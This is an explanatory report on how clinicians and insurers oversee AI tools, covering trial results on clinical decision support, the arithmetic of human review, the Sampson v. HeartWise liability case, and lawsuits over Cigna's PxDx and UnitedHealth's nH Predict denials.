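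A later version of the tool, AI Consult, ran throughout the visit and alerted the clinician only to possible errors, and the clinician decided how to respond. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it. These are relative reductions. If clinicians without the tool made a diagnostic error in a hypothetical 25 of every 100 visits, those with it would have made one in 21 of every 100.

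OpenAI conducted the study with Penda and had an interest in a good result. The study also counted errors in care, many of which may have done the patient no harm. A second trial provided some independent evidence about patients' health.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) reports this trial, which ran at 16 of Penda's clinics between April and July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0 per cent in the group without it.

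After adjustment for differences between the groups, the estimate reversed, to 23 per cent lower odds of treatment failure with AI. But the data are compatible with anything from 45 per cent lower odds to 8 per cent higher odds, so the trial does not establish a benefit. With only 196 failures, it could easily have missed a modest one.

The tool seemed to improve care. According to epocrates, a medical information service, reviewers who did not know which clinicians had used AI found more complete notes, more appropriate diagnoses and better treatment plans in the AI group. Better decisions may not have changed outcomes because many primary care patients recover within two weeks even if the clinician makes a mistake.

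Two weeks may also be too short to detect some of the benefit. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinical officer named Njeri who credited the tool with leading her to a whooshing sound in an infant's chest. A specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect and started treatment. Njeri said she would otherwise have sent the child home. Missing such a defect could cause serious harm without showing up as a treatment failure within two weeks, but we can't tell from one case how often this happens.

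The clinicians still had to judge the tool's output. Experts reviewed 1,000 of its most serious alerts and found more than 90 per cent safe and appropriate, but up to 100 were not. No serious adverse event was linked to the tool, so either the clinicians rejected the worst advice or it did little harm.

Penda's arrangement avoids some of the problems Bainbridge described. The clinician examines every patient and reaches her own diagnosis, so she keeps practising the skill she would need if the software failed. She also already knows the case when an alert appears, unlike an operator who has been watching a display for hours. She could still come to treat the absence of an alert as approval, much as the radiologists in Taib and colleagues' experiment overlooked cancers the software had not marked.

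### When adding a person lowers accuracy

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from medicine and other fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The pairs tended to lose accuracy on decision tasks and did better on tasks that involved creating something, such as a piece of writing.

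The result also depended on whether people or the model were better at the task. According to epocrates, collaboration improved results when people outperformed the model. When the model outperformed people, adding a person tended to make the results worse. A plausible explanation is that people who are good at a task can also recognize bad advice from the AI, while people who are worse at it than the AI often can't.

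An essay published in *JAMA* in August 2026 applies this pattern to doctors. According to Medical Economics, the essay argues that where AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, it also outperforms doctors who use AI, and that this could soon be true of some parts of medicine. The scores in the trials by Goh and Everett are consistent with the claim, but both trials used written cases, and an average over many experiments is weak evidence about any particular way of arranging the work, such as the one in the MASAI trial.

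Some arithmetic shows why a careful reviewer can make a good system worse. Suppose that a system is right with probability *a*. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers and spoils a share *o* of its right answers by replacing them with wrong ones. Accuracy after review is:

*a*(1 − *o*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

The first part is the right answers she leaves alone, and the second is the wrong answers she corrects. Review therefore raises accuracy only if (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *a* × *o*. The table applies the formula to two invented systems, each handling 1,000 cases.

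| | System right 90% of the time | System right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers before review | 100 | 10 |
| Wrong answers that the reviewer corrects | 40 (*c* = 0.40) | 3 (*c* = 0.30) |
| Right answers that the reviewer spoils | 18 (*o* = 0.02) | about 20 (*o* = 0.02) |
| Accuracy after review | 92.2% | 97.3% |

The reviewer improves the weaker system's results but worsens the stronger system's, mainly because the stronger system gives her fewer errors to correct and more right answers to change by mistake. She also catches a slightly smaller share of the stronger system's errors, as Endsley's automation conundrum would predict. But even if she still caught 40 per cent of them, she would correct only 4 answers and change about 20 right answers to wrong ones.

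Rearranging the condition shows that review introduces more errors than it corrects when the system's accuracy is above *c* / (*c* + *o*). A reviewer who corrects 30 per cent of errors and spoils 2 per cent of right answers lowers the accuracy of any system that is more than about 94 per cent accurate. To improve a system that is 99 per cent accurate, the same reviewer would have to spoil fewer than about 3 in every 1,000 right answers.

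The trial by Qazi and colleagues allows a rough estimate with real doctors. Doctors with sound advice still got the leading diagnosis wrong in 9.5 per cent of cases, and doctors with flawed advice got it right in about 62 per cent, on the assumption made above. If *o* is 0.095 and *c* is 0.62, review lowers the accuracy of any system that is right more than about 87 per cent of the time. This figure shouldn't be taken as a threshold for medicine, because the trial had only 44 doctors and six cases, and some doctors never looked at the advice. But it suggests that a reviewer can catch most of a system's errors and still lower overall accuracy.

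Reviewers may reject correct answers because they distrust machines. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, and epocrates reports that it appears in 75 per cent of studies on algorithmic advice and is strongest among people with high expertise. A more senior reviewer could therefore raise both *c* and *o*.

The formula does not include the reviewer's own accuracy. A doctor who is less accurate than the system can still improve its results if she changes only the answers she has a specific reason to change. For example, she may know something that isn't in the record, such as that the patient stopped taking his tablets last week. The written cases in these trials removed much of this advantage because they gave the doctor and the model the same information.

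Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, even though some do more harm than others. Let *H* be the average harm that an error would have done if the reviewer hadn't corrected it, and *h* the average harm done when the reviewer spoils a correct answer. Review then reduces total harm only if (1 − *a*) × *c* × *H* is greater than *a* × *o* × *h*. Counting harm this way can reverse the conclusion about both systems in the table.

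Suppose the systems decide which patients with chest pain need a blood test for a heart attack, and that an unnecessary test does 1 unit of harm while a missed heart attack does 50. With the stronger system, the 3 errors the doctor corrects might all be missed heart attacks, and the 20 she introduces might all be unnecessary tests. Her review would then prevent 150 units of harm and cause 20, so it would be worthwhile even though it lowers accuracy. With the weaker system, the 40 errors she corrects might all be unnecessary tests, and the 18 she introduces might all be heart attacks that the system had caught and she dismissed. Her review would then prevent 40 units of harm and cause 900, even though it raises accuracy.

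A hospital could use this difference when it decides what a reviewer may change. It might let a doctor add a test on her own but require a colleague's agreement before she cancels one the system recommended. Patients would have some unnecessary tests that she could have spared them, but one doctor's mistaken override could no longer send a heart attack patient home untested.

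## The Alabama heart-screening death and who is liable

Alicia Sampson, a widow in Alabama, sued the doctor, the clinic and the company that made the screening software after the doctor's check failed and her husband died. People now cite her case in arguments about who should pay for the mistakes of medical AI, although the software did little more than sort test results into two groups.

These facts come from the Alabama Supreme Court's opinion in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, as published on FindLaw. Sampson's husband, Joshua, lost his father to a congenital heart defect in December 2014, and the family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. In August 2015 Joshua, then 29, went to Isaac Health, a clinic in Albertville owned by two family doctors, William Nixon and Jeffrey Saylor. The clinic offered a heart-screening programme under licence from HeartWise, a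 Texas company.

The screening consisted of up to 31 tests, including an electrocardiogram (ECG) and an ultrasound of the heart. The clinic's staff ran the tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose employees entered them into the company's software. The software compared each result with built-in protocols and labelled it "normal" or "abnormal". HeartWise then returned a report for the doctor and the patient. No doctor reviewed the data before the report went out. A company representative said that HeartWise did not exercise clinical judgment for the clinic's patients.

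A technician at the clinic used the ultrasound to measure the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, and the report described the measurements as normal. Saylor did not believe that HeartWise ever received the images, and he testified that nobody interpreted the ultrasound film before Joshua died. Saylor read the ECG himself and judged it normal. A cardiologist who testified for the widow said the ECG's quality was so poor that he would have asked for another.

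In September a nurse practitioner went through the report with Joshua. According to his mother, who was in the room, the nurse told him to lose weight, exercise and give up tobacco, but said he was otherwise healthy. Seventeen days later he collapsed at home and died. A private autopsy found that his heart had lost its rhythm because of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital condition in which the heart muscle is too thick.

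People worked alongside the system. A technician took the measurements, a doctor read the ECG and the report, and a nurse practitioner explained the results. But according to Saylor, nobody had looked at the ultrasound film, and a "normal" label gave them no reason to check it.

### What the court decided

Alicia Sampson sued for wrongful death in 2017. She accused all the defendants of negligence and HeartWise and the clinic, but not the doctors, of fraud. In 2022 the trial court granted every defendant summary judgment, which ends a claim without a trial. The Alabama Supreme Court reversed part of that judgment on 26 May 2023, according to Justia's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*.

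| Defendant | Negligence | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| HeartWise | Cleared | Back to the trial court |
| Isaac Health | Back to the trial court | Cleared |
| Drs Nixon and Saylor | Back to the trial court | Not accused |

The court did not find anyone liable. It decided only which accusations could continue.

The negligence case against the doctors and their clinic continued because the trial court had wrongly granted them summary judgment on negligence when they had never asked for it. The court therefore did not decide whether the doctors were careless. Dissenting justices would have let the judgment stand because the widow had not first pointed out the mistake to the trial court.

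HeartWise defeated the negligence claim on several grounds. Its licence made it responsible for supplying the software, entering the measurements correctly and returning the report. Under clause 2.4, the clinic "retains final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". The widow had accused HeartWise of misreading the tests, failing to diagnose the condition and failing to refer her husband to a cardiologist. The court held that interpretation, diagnosis and referral were the doctors' responsibility.

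She argued that HeartWise still owed her husband a duty of care, because a mistake in its report could foreseeably injure a patient. She relied on an earlier case in which a hotel vending machine had electrocuted a child, and the court had held that the machine's distributor could owe a duty to people outside its contract with the hotel. The justices agreed that a mistake in a report could foreseeably hurt someone. But the only mistakes HeartWise could be responsible for were entering data wrongly and using inaccurate protocols, and she had neither alleged nor produced evidence of either.

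She also had not alleged in her complaint that HeartWise had designed the programme badly. Her own cardiologist said he was criticising the clinic, not HeartWise. The programme was meant for people in their fifties, he said, and the clinic should never have put a 29-year-old through it.

The final ground was that her accusations concerned medical care, which a malpractice statute governs in Alabama. Both sides agreed that the statute did not apply to HeartWise, because the company was not a healthcare provider. Keeping doctors out of its process had also made it easier to argue that HeartWise did not practise medicine.

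The fraud accusation concerned advertising. In court HeartWise described its product as a screening programme that could not diagnose anything, but its brochure claimed to eliminate "months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis". Joshua's mother testified that the family had probably looked at HeartWise's website before booking, and that he would have gone on the recommendation of his sister, a nurse. The majority thought a jury could reasonably find that the website had helped persuade him. HeartWise had not argued in the trial court that its advertising was true or had not caused the death, so the justices did not consider either point. They cleared the clinic of fraud because Joshua saw its sign and brochures only after he arrived for his appointment, and there was no evidence that he would have left without them.

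Later accounts tend to simplify the case. Bettelheim (2026) writes in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. But the licence was one of several grounds, and it did not end the fraud case. Developers would be taking a risk if they relied on *Sampson* to protect any product with such a clause, because the court did not decide what would happen if a patient proved that the software's protocols were wrong.

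### Malpractice and product liability

Malpractice is negligence by a professional. The patient has to show that the doctor owed her a duty, fell below the standard of care and injured her as a result. Wargotz and Ransom (2026), who lead Maryland's state medical society, describe this standard as what a reasonable majority of the doctor's peers would have done in the same situation. A hospital is liable for its employees' negligence and can also be negligent itself, for example by installing a program without testing it.

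Under product liability, the patient instead has to show that the product had a defect in its design, manufacture or warnings, and that the defect injured her. American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product, though this may be changing. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does.

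In the dosing example, where the program mistook pounds for kilograms, the patient could sue on both theories. The case against the doctor would be weak if the screen showed only the final dose, since a reasonable colleague might have signed the order too. The case against the hospital would be stronger, because its technician connected the wrong table and nobody ran a test. The developer might be liable for a design that accepted impossible weights without a warning. Each defendant would have good reason to blame the other two.

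A licence clause that names the doctor as the final decision-maker helps the developer. The patient never signed the licence, so the clause cannot take away her right to sue. But the developer can use it, as HeartWise did, to show that it never took on the task that went wrong. The developer can also argue that the doctor's decision caused the injury, since the doctor was free to reject the output. American courts already apply a similar idea to drugs and medical devices. Under the "learned intermediary" rule, a manufacturer that properly warns the doctor does not usually have to warn the patient.

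Holding the doctor responsible also has a practical advantage, because the doctor's signature is on the order, while finding a defect in the software may take an expert and a court order. Hilbert lists proving fault inside an opaque model as an unsolved problem.

Some contracts also include an indemnification clause, in which one party promises to cover the other's losses. A hospital that has agreed to indemnify a developer may end up paying for an injury that a court blamed on the software. KevinMD's *clinical ai liability lands on you not the vendor* (2026), an opinion piece, criticizes vendors' terms for putting the risk of a model's mistakes on the clinician's licence. It argues that disclaiming everything was tolerable when software only scheduled appointments, but not when software writes a suicide risk assessment.

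There is a reasonable case for leaving the decision, and the liability, with the doctor. She can examine the patient, ask about his family and order another test, none of which the developer can do. In *Sampson*, if the widow's cardiologist was right, the crucial mistake was to use a programme meant for people in their fifties on a young man with a family history. The clinic was much better placed than a company in Texas to avoid that.

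But the clause is the same whether or not the doctor can check the output. HeartWise compared its software to an X-ray, which a doctor orders and then interprets. A doctor interprets an X-ray by looking at the image, while a report marked "normal" gives her someone else's conclusion. The comparison works only if she also has the time and information to check that conclusion.

### Moral crumple zones and liability sinks

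The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system they had limited control over fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology.

The best-known example is probably the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. In March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself at night struck her as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, the test operator, was behind the wheel to monitor the car and take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone.

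The board also found serious problems with the car and with Uber. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software kept reclassifying her, and its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking and cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The board named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

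Vasquez did something wrong, and the idea of a moral crumple zone does not require her to be innocent. The complaint is that she alone faced charges for a failure Uber had made more likely. The vigilance research Bainbridge described gave Uber good reason to expect her attention to lapse. A second operator might have noticed Vasquez looking at her phone, and working brakes might have made her lapse harmless.

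The equivalent in compensation law is the "liability sink". In *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (2024), Tom Lawton and colleagues argued that the usual arrangement reduces a clinician to a "sense check" on the AI while leaving her legally accountable for the decision. In June 2026 the Medical Protection Society made the same argument on behalf of its members. The society has a financial interest in the matter because it supports doctors in Britain who face negligence claims and helps pay those claims.

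Whether the liability sink argument is convincing depends on what the doctor could have found out. If a radiologist accepted a false alarm without looking at the marked spot, calling her a liability sink would be an excuse. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of doctors in the United States, gives a better example in Bettelheim's article. An AI system might recommend a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the doctor might have no way to check the information it used.

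*Sampson* falls between the two. The doctors could choose whom to screen and could have looked at the ultrasound film, so they had more control than the typical liability sink. They did not write the protocols the software used, but nobody showed that the protocols were wrong.

### How jurors judge a doctor who disagrees

A doctor who expects to be sued will think about how her decision would look to a jury. Wargotz and Ransom describe a "lose-lose" trap that many doctors fear, in which a patient may sue them for ignoring correct AI advice or for following incorrect advice. But the two risks may not be equal.

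In an experiment published in *Nature Health* in 2026, 282 mock jurors judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality that AI had flagged. About 75 per cent found that he had breached his duty to the patient when he had read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, compared with 53 per cent when he had read it both before and after. The difference is too large to put down to chance with this many jurors.

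The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, so the extra reading did not help the patient. The jurors probably took the extra reading as a sign of care. Reading first also gave him an opinion to compare with the AI's, so he seemed to have weighed two views instead of ignoring a warning. Yet in Pesapane's small experiment, reading first barely protected radiologists from wrong advice. A hospital could therefore require the extra reading mainly because it helps in court.

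About half of the jurors sided against even the more careful radiologist. An earlier experiment suggests that the AI's answer also affects the verdict. Michael Bernstein and colleagues reported in *NEJM AI* in 2025 that 73 per cent of participants sided against a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had found. The share was 50 per cent when the AI had also missed the bleed and 56 per cent when the radiologist had not used AI.

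This gives doctors a reason to agree with a flag they believe is wrong. Suppose a radiologist wants to dismiss 100 flags and would be right about 97 of them. If she dismisses them all, three patients go home with an abnormality the software had found, and each could show a jury the flag she rejected. If she orders another scan for all 100, 97 patients get a scan they did not need, but few would have grounds to sue. Her safest course is to follow every flag, even though her judgment is almost always correct.

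When the software flags nothing, a radiologist who misses a tumour can point out that the AI missed it too, and the 2025 experiment suggests that some jurors will sympathise. Fear of a lawsuit may therefore push her to accept false alarms but do little to make her look for cancers the software has missed.

Neither experiment shows what happens in real trials, because mock jurors have no real defendant in front of them and most malpractice claims end before a jury hears them. But doctors can act on their fear of liability without knowing the true odds. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) notes that the standard of care may come to include AI. If most radiologists start to follow AI flags to protect themselves, doing so could become what is expected of a reasonable radiologist, and a colleague who used her own judgment would be in an even weaker legal position.

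### The American Medical Association's proposals

Doctors' organisations have argued for years about how much of this liability their members should carry. According to Law360, the Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license and discipline doctors, published principles that the AMA's Jesse Ehrenfeld read as making doctors solely liable for harm from AI tools. He wanted liability to be shared, with responsibility going to whoever is best placed to reduce the harm. Glenn Cohen, a health law professor at Harvard, was also surprised by the emphasis on doctors, and suggested that hospitals should bear some liability if they buy and introduce AI badly. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026) reports that the federation has since started work on new recommendations.

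MedTech Dive describes an earlier AMA policy that would make the developers of autonomous AI, not doctors, liable for its medical errors. The AMA developed this position in two documents in October 2026. The first, a non-binding document from 13 October, covers AI that performs clinical functions with some independence. Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* explains that it would assign accountability according to each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm.

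The second document, from 29 October, addresses liability and gives doctors, developers and healthcare organisations separate responsibilities, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026). The AMA argues that doctors shouldn't have to be the safeguard against AI harming patients when so much of the AI's development and use is outside their control. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the association also objects to the indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts.

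On 9 November the AMA's House of Delegates, which sets its policy, voted to seek legislation. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the association wants to protect doctors who choose not to use an AI tool or decline its recommendation. When a defective product injures a patient, the vendor, manufacturer or distributor would be liable instead of the doctor. Bettelheim adds that the AMA wants the same protection for doctors who used a product as intended. Hospitals, insurers and vendors that required doctors to use a particular product would be liable for its harmful errors. AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

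Protecting a doctor who follows AI advice would remove one of her reasons to check it. Protecting a doctor who rejects the advice would instead weaken the pressure that the juror experiments revealed, so she could dismiss a flag she thought was wrong. California has moved in a similar direction with a 2026 law that, KFF reports, requires health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgment when they use AI tools.

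How far it would do so depends on the words "as intended". If the developer's instructions require the doctor to verify every output, a doctor who accepts one without checking it has not used the product as intended and would lose her protection. Because the developer writes those instructions, it could demand more checking than any busy doctor can manage, and so recreate the effect of HeartWise's clause through the user manual. A legislature could prevent this by protecting any doctor who made the checks that were realistic given her time and information.

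The AMA also holds that doctors must direct the use of AI in healthcare, as Henry (2026) writes on its website in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*. Critics could fairly ask why people who insist on directing a tool should not answer for its results. The AMA's best reply, in its October governance framework, is that a doctor can have authority over a patient's treatment without controlling how a company trained or updated its software. On that principle, the doctor should remain liable for mistakes she could have caught.

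Bettelheim reports that hospitals also generally favour making developers and vendors responsible for monitoring how well AI systems perform, because outsiders find it hard to identify flaws in them. But a developer may not know how its product performs on one hospital's patients, and the hospital can test that with its own records. AdvaMed, the trade group for device makers, wants the Food and Drug Administration to keep its current methods for evaluating devices that use generative AI, and to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. If developers escape both liability and close monitoring, they face little outside pressure to find their own errors.

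Groups that represent injured patients have long opposed limits on malpractice claims, arguing that the threat of a lawsuit makes doctors more careful. The same argument applies to a liability shield for doctors who use AI, and research on earlier limits gives it some support. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black found that preventable complications in hospitals gradually became more common after five states capped malpractice damages. But Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber compared military patients who could not sue with patients who could, and found that those who could not sue received about 5 per cent less intensive hospital care with no measurable harm to their health. Neither study concerned AI, but together they suggest that fear of lawsuits leads doctors to provide some care that helps patients and some that is wasteful.

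Patients could also lose compensation. If the law protected the doctor, and the developer successfully argued that its licence left the decision to the doctor, an injured patient might have nobody to sue. The responsibility gap that some philosophers fear would then be a practical problem for the patient's family. To prevent this, the AMA demands that vendors accept liability and carry insurance, as the developer in Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals already does. But insurance pays only when there is a valid claim, and a patient who could no longer sue her doctor for a careless check would have to prove a defect in software that she cannot inspect. A legislature could protect the doctor only if the vendor had accepted liability in writing and agreed to hand over the system's records after an injury.

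## Doctors signing off automated insurance denials

American health insurers also have a doctor sign off on denials made by software, but this doctor works for the insurer and usually never meets the patient. She decides whether the insurer will pay, and the patient may learn of her only from her signature on the refusal letter.

### Why a doctor must sign

Most American health plans pay only for care that is "medically necessary", which roughly means that accepted medical standards support it for the patient's condition. An insurer may check this before treatment (prior authorisation), during a stay in a hospital or nursing facility, or after the bill arrives. ProPublica reported in 2023 that a nurse usually screens the claim and passes it to a medical director, a doctor on the insurer's staff.

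A computer can refuse a claim because the patient's cover has lapsed. But deciding that a patient didn't need a blood test takes medical knowledge, so many states require a doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Regulators told ProPublica that they expect these doctors to examine the patient's records, consult the coverage policy and use their own expertise.

The requirement also adds what Crootof and colleagues call friction. Former insurance executives said processing a denial this way can cost a few hundred dollars, so insurers often found it cheaper to pay a small claim than to dispute it.

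### Cigna's PxDx

Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, used a system called PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") to dispute small claims cheaply. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described the system from internal documents and interviews with former employees. Cigna listed the tests and procedures it accepted for particular illnesses, and software flagged claims whose procedure was not listed for the diagnosis. A medical director could then sign a batch of denials without opening any patient's file. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said, adding that fifty claims took ten seconds.

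According to the documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total, or two and a half 40-hour weeks for one doctor. At five minutes per claim, the work would have taken 25,000 hours, enough to occupy more than 70 doctors full-time for the same two months.

The doctors may have reviewed a few difficult claims carefully despite the short average time, but they can't have done this for many. Spending two minutes on just one claim in every hundred would have used up all 100 hours.

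Review time can expose a sham review, because nobody can read a medical record in a second. It is weaker evidence that a review was real, because a doctor who keeps a file open for ten minutes may be doing something else. More time would not have helped Cigna's doctors much unless they had also opened the files. Two of them said the claims sent to them lacked even basic information such as the patient's gender.

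Many of these denials might not have saved Cigna money if doctors had properly reviewed the claims. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It expected to deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. A proper review, at a few hundred dollars per claim, would have cost more than that, and Cigna would probably have kept paying for the test.

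Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed PxDx, argued that it simply identified claims Cigna had a right to deny, and that everyone gains when insurers refuse unnecessary care. This is a reasonable defence of using a fixed list, which treats patients consistently, and some tests are wasteful. But it doesn't explain what the doctor's signature added, and Muney himself said that no doctor or nurse reviewed PxDx denials.

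Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. It also said the description of doctors rejecting claims without examining them was incorrect, but declined to give details. Cigna pointed out that PxDx applied only after treatment, so nobody went without care because of it, though patients could still receive an unexpected bill. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, doubted the company's account of the system's purpose because Cigna had been paying these claims before.

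Patients have since sued Cigna. InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials* reports that, in one of these cases, the company argued that the suits rest on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works and when Cigna uses it. In its formal answer to the patients' complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". Hoff (2026) reported in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that the patients asked a federal court in California on 30 October 2026 to let them sue on behalf of 3 million members. That request concerns who may join the case and does not address whether Cigna broke the law.

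### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

nH Predict makes a forecast about a patient, whereas PxDx applied a fixed list. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses nH Predict for people in Medicare Advantage, the private version of the federal insurance programme for older Americans. After a hospital stay, some of these patients need daily nursing or rehabilitation in a skilled nursing facility, and the insurer has to decide how long to keep paying.

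UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a planning tool that estimates how long a patient will stay, how much function she will regain and how much help she will need at home. About 2,000 care coordinators, including nurses and physical therapists, work directly with patients and facilities, and they can approve care but can't deny it. A coordinator who can't establish that care is necessary refers the case to one of about 122 doctors. The company says these doctors make every denial on medical grounds without relying on nH Predict.

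The families of former patients give a different account in a lawsuit they filed in November 2023. The lead case concerns Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, published in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The families allege that the software, not a doctor, ended his coverage.

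The newsletter also reports that naviHealth's 2023 target was to keep stays within 1 per cent of the length the software predicted, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a predicted stay of 20 days, that margin is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, it left almost no room for clinical judgment. If it applied to the average across many patients, a coordinator could let one stay run over but would be under pressure to cut another short.

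Even on UnitedHealth's own account, the forecast can affect a denial by a doctor who never sees the forecast. Coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to check whether a patient still needs the facility. An early check lets them refer the case to a doctor, who might not otherwise have considered it for another week. UnitedHealth says coordinators remain responsible for the schedule and use their clinical judgment. How much they rely on that judgment probably depends on how the company evaluates them.

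The families also allege that about 90 per cent of appeals against these denials succeeded. This is not the software's error rate, though it is often repeated as one, because by their account only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals, with no information about the other 99,800. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far lower than 90 per cent.

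### What the court has decided

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the families' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let them proceed with claims that UnitedHealth broke its contract and its duty of good faith. UnitedHealth had promised in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The case is about whether it kept that promise, not whether each patient needed more care. A court may have to decide whether a doctor "makes" a decision if she merely confirms one that software has effectively made.

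UnitedHealth wanted the first stage of evidence-gathering to focus on whether it had used nH Predict in place of doctors in the named patients' cases. The court refused, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) then required documents about whether the company designed the tool to replace doctors' decisions, how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who make recommendations, and what its internal AI review board did. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the source code or the data.

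The order cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because naviHealth took over the reviews at the same time as UnitedHealth adopted nH Predict, this does not prove that the software caused the increase. The court expressly left open whether nH Predict decides coverage.

UnitedHealth Group, in *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026), filed in August, called the central allegation false and noted that no fact witnesses had yet given depositions. In the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the families propose to measure their losses partly by how much members overpaid for their plans. On that theory, members paid for a real medical decision as part of their plan, so even one who never had a claim denied could have lost something. Elkins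 (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the families until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent other members, and expects the case to be ready for trial in December 2027.

### What the new rules require

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, was an early law regulating this use of software. Other states followed, and the federal government included a role for clinicians in its own programme, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. WISeR began in six states in January 2026 and pays technology companies to review requests for certain services under traditional Medicare, such as skin substitutes and some knee operations.

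| Rule | Who decides on a denial | What else it specifies |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1120 | A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues | The reviewer must consider the patient's history and circumstances and the treating provider's recommendation |
| Arizona's HB 2175 | The insurer's medical director, who must review each denial individually | She must use independent medical judgment and not rely solely on another source's recommendation |
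| Texas's SB 815 | An automated system may not make the decision, even partly | The state may audit an insurer's use of these systems at any time |
| Medicare's WISeR model | A licensed clinician | The company doing the reviews earns a share of the money Medicare saves |

SB 1120 is the most specific about what information a doctor must consider. A doctor who signed PxDx denials the way ProPublica described would break it, because she would not have considered the patient's history. Arizona's law is more specific about the doctor's independence, and its requirement of individual review seems to rule out signing in batches. But the word "solely" is weak, because a doctor who glances at the diagnosis and agrees with the software could argue that she relied on both the diagnosis and the software.

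None of these rules sets a minimum review time. There are good reasons for this, since some claims are simple and a minimum would not guarantee a real review. A legislature could instead require insurers to record how long doctors spend on each denial and report the times to the regulator. Cigna already sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they cleared PxDx cases, so keeping such records can't be prohibitively expensive.

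The three state laws also don't regulate how insurers pay and evaluate their reviewers. Pay is an obvious concern in WISeR, where the company earns more when Medicare pays for less. Medicare adjusts the company's pay for the quality of its work, and software can't refuse a request without a clinician. But the clinician works for the company, so she may have a reason not to overrule the software even when she has the time and records to do so.

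Federal law largely prevents states from regulating Medicare Advantage plans and health plans that employers fund themselves, so SB 1120 would not have protected a patient like Lokken even in California. In guidance issued in February 2024, the federal agency that runs Medicare told Medicare Advantage insurers that they may use software to predict how long a patient will need care, but can't end care based on that prediction alone.

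### Appeals and audits

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, was one of the patients whose claims Cigna refused through PxDx. He had bone pain, and the $350 blood test that Cigna refused to cover had confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although doctors document a deficiency by testing for it. He then took the case to an outside reviewer, who read his medical record and found the test justified. That decision came seven months after the test, and Cigna then paid.

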